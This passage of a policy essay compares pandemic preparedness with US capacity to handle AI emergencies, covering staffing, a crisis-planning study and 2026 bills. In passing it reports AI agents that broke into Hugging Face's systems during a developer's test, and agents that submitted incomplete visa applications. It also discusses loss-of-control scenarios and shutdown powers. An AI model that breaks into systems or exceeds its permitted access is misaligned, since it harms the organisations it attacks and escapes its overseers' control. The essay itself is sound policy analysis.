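The approval system then turned one laboratory's mistake into a national shortage. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical products, had expected the CDC's test to meet the country's early needs. For weeks many laboratories couldn't use it, and no other test had authorization. The FDA had little contact with public health laboratories and was slow to realize how few people they were testing, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). When the FDA relaxed its requirements, new tests appeared quickly,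 but some were unreliable and the agency had to take further action against them. South Korea had compared each company's test with its own method and checked that laboratories could use the test before they began testing.

This contrast supports the claim that capacity matters in a crisis, but gives less support to the claim that recent cuts did the damage. BuzzFeed News traced the neglect of the CDC's laboratories back decades, through several administrations, and also blamed Congress and the agency's own leaders. The laboratory that failed in 2020 had not recently lost a large staff, because it had never had one.

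South Korea also had advantages that did not come from reform. Park and colleagues, who work for the disease agency and are describing its success, acknowledge that the COVID-19 test used the same basic technique as the Zika test and that the country had its own manufacturers. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* adds that people who remembered MERS followed health advice more closely than they had in 2015, and that South Korea had among the most hospital beds per person of any rich country. But the steps between 28 January and 7 February followed a procedure that did not exist before MERS, and public caution seems unlikely to explain how 47 laboratories were trained in ten days.

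*COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many experts thought the reforms insufficient because the government had not built specialized hospitals for infectious diseases or made the disease agency independent. South Korea had fixed the specific thing that went wrong in the previous outbreak, and the next virus happened to be similar.

### Ready for the wrong emergency

Kim argues that each country's emergency law reflects the crisis that produced it. The American law followed the anthrax letters of 2001, when about 10,000 people needed advice on taking antibiotics and the CDC kept changing its instructions. Officials then focused on getting medicine to many people quickly. One programme planned to supply whole cities within 48 hours, with postal workers delivering pills to homes. South Korea's law covered medical devices such as test kits but not drugs or vaccines. In 2020 South Korea began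 testing quickly, while the United States was quick to authorize vaccines.

This comparison covers only two countries, so other explanations are possible. American companies developed several of the vaccines, and South Korea had fewer infections and so less reason to hurry. But the pattern is plausible, and Britain is another example.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) examined the government's pandemic plan, which officials had written in 2011 for influenza. They assumed that the government could not stop a new flu from spreading and should concentrate on coping with the effects. That left little in place for large-scale testing and tracing, or for deciding when to close schools and businesses. The inquiry found the plan outdated and inflexible, and concluded that the government "virtually abandoned" it on first facing the pandemic, as The National (2024) reported.

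In 2016 British health officials held an exercise based on MERS, a coronavirus, and discussed what they could learn from South Korea. As with Crimson Contagion, officials knew about the gap but did not close it. The inquiry also complained of "reams of documentation" full of jargon, so the amount of planning did not show how useful it was. The usual remedy is to plan around capabilities, such as a testing system that could handle any new virus, instead of predicted threats.

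Britain and the United States ranked in the top two in the 2019 index, but important parts of both countries' preparations did not suit the pandemic they got. This is good evidence for the objection that capacity on paper often fails, but it doesn't show that they would have done as well with no preparation. British hospitals, for instance, could use some of the protective equipment the government had stored for a flu pandemic, although they needed much more.

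### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme that began in May 2020, is the best-known example of a government building capacity quickly in an emergency. Officials paid companies to set up factories and make doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked, so the government took on much of the financial risk of failure. The FDA authorized the first two vaccines in December, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken years.

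Much of the work behind the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines came before Operation Warp Speed. Researchers had worked for many years on messenger RNA, the technique behind both vaccines. Government scientists studying MERS had learned how to hold that virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and they could apply this to the new virus within days. Since 2006, HHS had also had an office that specialized in contracts for emergency medicines. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March 2020, two months before the operation began. Pfizer and BioNTech developed theirs without the operation's research money, though a large advance order from the government assured them of a buyer.

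Some of the emergency capacity that the government bought in advance failed when it was used. In 2012 the government contracted with Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore ready to make vaccines in an emergency. In 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, mistakes at the plant ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

Operation Warp Speed therefore supports both sides. A determined government with a lot of money did in months what normally takes years, which suggests that missing capacity can be built quickly. But it could do so because others had already spent more than a decade on the slowest parts. The United States had also recorded about 300,000 COVID-19 deaths by the time the first Americans outside the trials were vaccinated.

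### From viruses to AI models

The American losses that did the most harm drew less attention before 2020 than less harmful ones. The closure of a White House office was easy to report, while hardly anyone outside the CDC knew about a laboratory with two or three scientists. The same could be true of AI. The departure of 200 experts in 2025 is the most visible loss, but the weakness that matters in an emergency may be in an office that was always understaffed.

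Like that laboratory, CAISI is a small technical team that the government might suddenly ask to lead during a crisis. It is much better funded, but it would still need help from specialists at the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and elsewhere. An agreement on who must lend staff, and how quickly, would cost very little compared with the larger budgets that CAISI's supporters propose. The CDC lacked such an agreement even between its own laboratories.

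South Korea's use of private laboratories is also relevant, since most people who can evaluate frontier models work for companies or non-profits. The government could approve outside evaluators in advance and call on them when its own staff were overwhelmed. It would need enough expertise to check their work, as the Korean agency did, or it might get the AI equivalent of the FDA's unreliable tests. Korean officials also published their test method so that companies could copy it, but publishing a detailed method for finding out how well a model hacks may help hackers.

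Old solutions will also be harder to reuse with AI. The ten-day response depended on a technique that works for most viruses once scientists know the genome, and AI has no equivalent. Learning to test whether a chatbot will help with anthrax does not by itself prepare evaluators for a group of agents that breaks into another company's computers. An AI attack can also be over long before a ten-day plan is complete; the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

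The findings on trust apply only partly to AI emergencies. In a pandemic, hundreds of millions of people have to change how they live, but in an AI emergency a few developers and the operators of important systems might have to act. Trust between strangers would then matter less, and it would matter more whether a company trusted officials to treat its warning fairly and whether a hospital believed an official notice to disconnect a system. The Commerce Department made it harder for officials to earn that trust from companies when it restricted Anthropic's models without giving a reason.

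Pandemics can't show whether losing preparedness is worse than losing rules, because no company owns a natural virus or has to report on it. With AI, governments can choose stricter oversight of developers instead of a better emergency response, so a failed response may do less harm if rules have already made an emergency less likely.

Pandemic preparedness would matter directly if someone used an AI model to help make a dangerous pathogen, because officials would want the same laboratories, masks, vaccines and experienced staff as in any other outbreak. The Washington Post reported that Trump's second White House has at times had nobody working solely on biological threats. Officials could answer, as Morrison did in 2020, that other offices have taken over the work.

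## How quickly can missing capacity be built after a shock?

Lost capacity can be the main cost of deregulation only if the loss outlasts the deregulation. If the government could replace missing staff, laws and plans within a few months of a scare, the 2025 turn would have left the country exposed only briefly. Operation Warp Speed showed that money can cut years of work to months when others have already done the slowest parts, so how long the gap lasts depends on what is missing.

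### A missed year of hiring

Staff numbers follow simple arithmetic, because each year an agency loses some people and hires others:

Staff next year = (1 − yearly loss rate) × staff now + hires

Two hypothetical agencies each start with 30 people and lose 20 per cent of their staff a year. The steady agency hires 26 people every year. The interrupted agency hires only six a year for the first two years, just enough to replace those who leave, and 26 a year after that.

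| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agency | 30 | 50 | 66 | 78.8 | 89.0 |
| Interrupted agency | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 66 |
| Gap | 0 | 20 | 36 | 28.8 | 23.0 |

Once hiring recovers, the gap shrinks only because the larger agency loses more people each year. The gap falls by 20 per cent a year, so it halves in about three years. To close it by the end of year 4, the interrupted agency would have to hire about 39 people a year instead of 26.

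The staffing losses of 2025 are less likely to do lasting damage if turnover is high, because many of the people who would have been hired that year would soon have left anyway. If 40 per cent of staff left each year, the gap from a missed year of hiring would halve in about 16 months, whereas at 5 per cent it would take more than 13 years. CAISI's turnover is unlikely to be low, because it recruits from a small pool of people whom AI companies also want, and Michael Kratsios recommends short "tours of duty" there. Even at 20 per cent a year, about two-thirds of the people it might have hired in 2025 would have left by 2030.

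Headcount overstates the interrupted agency's capacity, though. At the end of year 4, each agency has about 47 people hired in the previous two years. The steady agency also has 42 with longer service, while the interrupted agency has 19, so the whole gap is in experienced staff. That would be serious in banking, where examiners take three to five years to train. It may matter less in AI, because methods change so fast that someone who tested chatbots in 2023 has had to learn how to test groups of agents.

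The model also assumes that an agency can hire as many people as it can pay. Some candidates may turn down a post at CAISI at any salary after Collin Burns lost the top job there within four days. An agency that candidates distrust could keep missing its hiring targets long after its budget recovers.

A loss that lasts for many years is more likely to be in laws, procedures, security clearances and trust, none of which a new recruit can supply on the first day. A top-secret clearance often takes many months, and a law can take several sessions of Congress.

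### What a government can't improvise

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the capabilities a government would need to have ready before an AI crisis. They wrote just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three conditions. In the cyber scenarios, these were whether somebody intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether it acted without human approval.

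The team chose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood, because experts disagree too much about AI for a probability ranking to be useful. They cite Britain's pandemic plan, which was written for influenza, as an example of what can go wrong when officials prepare for the top-ranked threat.

They then crossed the scenarios with 65 government capabilities. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model or cutting off computing power. For each pairing, a rater asked:

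- whether the scenario created a need for the capability;
- whether a competent government could field it in time without specific preparation;
- whether the response would fail without it because nothing could take its place.

The rater also scored how much the capability would help and how much it would harm others, each on a scale of one to three.

Of the 13 capabilities the team rated, 12 generally needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control, 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The last two gaps are probably smaller because governments already have public health agencies and teams that respond to hacking.

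Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government with most of these capabilities may be little better off than one with none. For example, if each of the 12 independently has a 90 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 are ready is about 28 per cent (0.9^12).

These results are weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. Mengesha and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and say they don't hold them strongly. A rating of whether a government could do something in time is a guess when no government has ever done it, as with containing a runaway AI system. When several scenarios fitted, the team also preferred the more severe one, and severe scenarios tend to require more. The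 team didn't audit any real government, so the study can't show which capabilities the United States lacks.

The pilot is more useful for deciding what to do first. The team ranked capabilities under several decision rules, such as favouring those that never backfire or insuring only against the worst cases. Getting institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under almost all of them. Both cost little to prepare, since a government can name a lead agency for each kind of crisis and find out in advance whom to call at each company. But getting institutions to act together changed the course of a crisis in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model. A government therefore also needs to make sure that someone it can call is able to switch the model off.

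### Britain built a team in a year

UK AISI is the best evidence that a government can build expertise quickly. In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. Officials modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and reported to the prime minister. At the time, the responsible department employed one specialist in frontier AI research.

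The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and had published the results of tests on five models. It had started from almost nothing and grown slightly faster than the steady agency in the example. New models and public warnings from researchers had caused enough alarm to prompt this growth, although nobody had died in an AI disaster.

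Several things helped the UK institute build capacity quickly. It got its money before anyone had settled exactly what it would do, and it could pay researchers more than ordinary civil servants earn. It hired outside firms for specialized tests while it was still recruiting. London also had an unusually large number of AI researchers, partly because Google DeepMind is based there. The US institute opened in the same month with up to $10 million for its first budget year, so comparing the two gives evidence mainly about money and political backing, and only partly about how long the work takes.

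UK AISI hired staff faster than it gained access to the models. Leading companies had agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test new models before release, but in spring 2024 some had reportedly still not given the institute that access. Britain has never passed a law requiring it, so even with an excellent team, UK AISI could not compel a company that refused.

### What Washington rebuilt in 2026

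American officials had their own shocks in 2026, first from Mythos's capabilities and then from the attack on Hugging Face. The table sorts the main responses by the capacity they would add.

| Measure | Mainly adds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Procedure and shared staff | Running since July |
| White House accord | Voluntary company promises | Six companies signed in September |
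| Super Intelligence Force | Plans | Report due around 1 February 2027 |
| H.R. 9363 | Money, expert posts and a legal basis for CAISI | Passed by a House committee in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Legal powers and reporting duties | One of its two main sponsors is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Legal power to order a shutdown | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory testing | In committee |

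The White House moved fastest where it needed nothing from Congress. It launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sorting and fixing software flaws, within two months of the June order that called for one. Engineers at companies and agencies already knew how to do most of this work, so officials mainly had to bring them together.

The White House accord took little time because it consists of promises by companies, which give the government no new staff or powers. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said the government must now turn these commitments into action, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

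Clayton's force has 120 days from 4 October to send Trump its recommendations. One of its central priorities is to decide how companies report incidents and how the government responds. Clayton has pointed to tests between May and August in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter also raises the possibility of a legal duty to report hacking, security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. The administration let a much weaker reporting proposal lapse in 2025, and less than two years later it was considering this broader one.

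At its first meeting, the force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The president's science advisers, under David Sacks, will also study the risks. The force's vice chairs include Scott Kupor, whose Office of Personnel Management oversees federal hiring, which could help with the staff shortage. But the force will produce its report by February, and anyone it persuades to hire testers or write emergency procedures will start after that. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

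In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force gives the federal government more lawyers who understand AI. But if they got courts to block the reporting requirements in California or New York before Congress passed a federal requirement, officials would hear about fewer incidents.

### Permission to spend is not money

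H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law, would authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reports. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously after its main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million. At the staffing cost that Egan and colleagues use, $20 million would pay for about 58 people and $100 million for about 292, with nothing left for computing.

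An agency that started with 30 people and hired 26 a year could reach 58 in less than two years. But Congress authorizes spending in one law and provides the money in another, and it has not yet done either for the larger CAISI. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) notes that the government is on stopgap funding until 11 December. CAISI is therefore still waiting for money that both parties on the committee agree it needs, more than half a year after Mythos.

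H.R. 9363 also deals with recruitment and trust. It would let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts at senior executive rates, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap on these posts but withdrew that as well. For five years after the bill became law, no level of government could regulate a company using information that the company had shared with CAISI, and CAISI would need the company's consent to publish that information. These limits would answer lawyers who warn developers that helping the government could expose them to regulation, but they would also make it harder to use what CAISI learned to fix a dangerous practice.

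A wider proposal from the summer would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and Republicans hope to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). This appears to be a version of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft of that act for comment on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), would also renew the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about hacking threats, and support the volunteers and companies that maintain critical open-source software.

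CISA may also get more help. On 12 November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for it in fiscal 2027, with protections for its staff, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Money alone would bring back few of the senior officials who have left, and new staff would need time to get to know the hospitals and water companies they would be helping.

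### New legal powers, still on paper

Congress has written bills quickly. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, comes closest to the standing authority that officials lacked in June. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require developers to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

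Unlike the export rule that Howard Lutnick used against Anthropic, this power would apply to a model inside the company that made it. But it might not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because a three-day break-in at another company is hard to describe as an imminent catastrophe.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, which it could use after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Under the terms described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to be able to shut down any system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million the previous year. They would have 15 days to report serious incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

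Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants to make testing compulsory. His American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to new models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each model and could extend that once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can't replace the government because they lack capacity and security clearances. Officials could ease that shortage now by giving some outside testers clearances.

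None of these measures includes a public exercise to practise deciding whether to suspend a model, although such an exercise would need neither a new law nor much money. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a "rapid-response body" after AI failures. The caucus would use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what had happened and inform Congress. That may help legislators, but the officials who would have to act in the first hours work in the executive branch.

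### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers in November and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* therefore predicts that hearings, document demands and testimony from company executives will come before any comprehensive law. Some of this could improve the flow of information without new legislation. Leading House Democrats have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. The companies can refuse, but refusing will be harder once those Democrats control the committees and can issue subpoenas.

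A reporting duty seems the most likely part of the new legal capacity to become law. The FRONTIER Act includes one, as does the plan of Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and Clayton's force is considering one. The dispute is mostly over whether federal law should override state rules. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on reporting, audits and transparency. Trahan is reworking it to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte, her Republican partner, hasn't agreed. Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus and the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, says he would reject federal rules that stop states from going further.

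Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its current term ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce a new one, as CAISI's supporters did after 2024.

### The case for waiting

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma that applies to all these bills. Early on, a government can easily change how people use a new technology but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and resist change. Those who favour waiting put more weight on the early lack of knowledge. They point out that a bad rule can last for decades, and that politicians who won't act now will be willing to after a real emergency.

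The Kill Switch Act is good evidence for their view. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model it hadn't released, so the bill would probably not have applied to the attack that prompted it. The sponsors may have written much of the text earlier, but if they had waited another month, they would have had OpenAI's technical report and METR's independent investigation to work from.

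History also supports the claim about political will. Congress created the power to close a firm like Lehman after Lehman failed, and South Korea created its emergency procedure for tests after MERS. According to National Law Review, comprehensive AI legislation may stay out of reach without a major incident, even though 66 per cent of registered voters in an October poll wanted more regulation of AI.

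Relying on a shock to build missing capacity works only if the shock is bad enough. The scares of 2026 produced bills within days or weeks, but by early December, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, none of them had become law. Congress passed its pandemic relief law so quickly in 2020 because the danger was obvious to everyone. By the time an AI emergency frightened Congress that much, officials would probably already have needed the missing powers and staff.

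It also makes more sense to delay rules than to delay building expertise. Companies must obey a badly designed rule until Congress or an agency changes it, whereas the government can end a badly chosen research project next month and move its staff to a better one. Officials who have studied real incidents are also more likely to notice when a draft law would not cover the latest one. Sceptics of regulation may worry that a large testing office will look for reasons to write rules, but Congress can limit that risk by giving the office no power to make them, as with CAISI now.

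Gottheimer's bill illustrates the risk of passing rules before the government has the staff to carry them out. Under the bill, a company could release its model if the NSA didn't finish its review by the deadline. With too few testers, the agency would have to choose between rushing its reviews and letting companies release some of the most capable models unreviewed.
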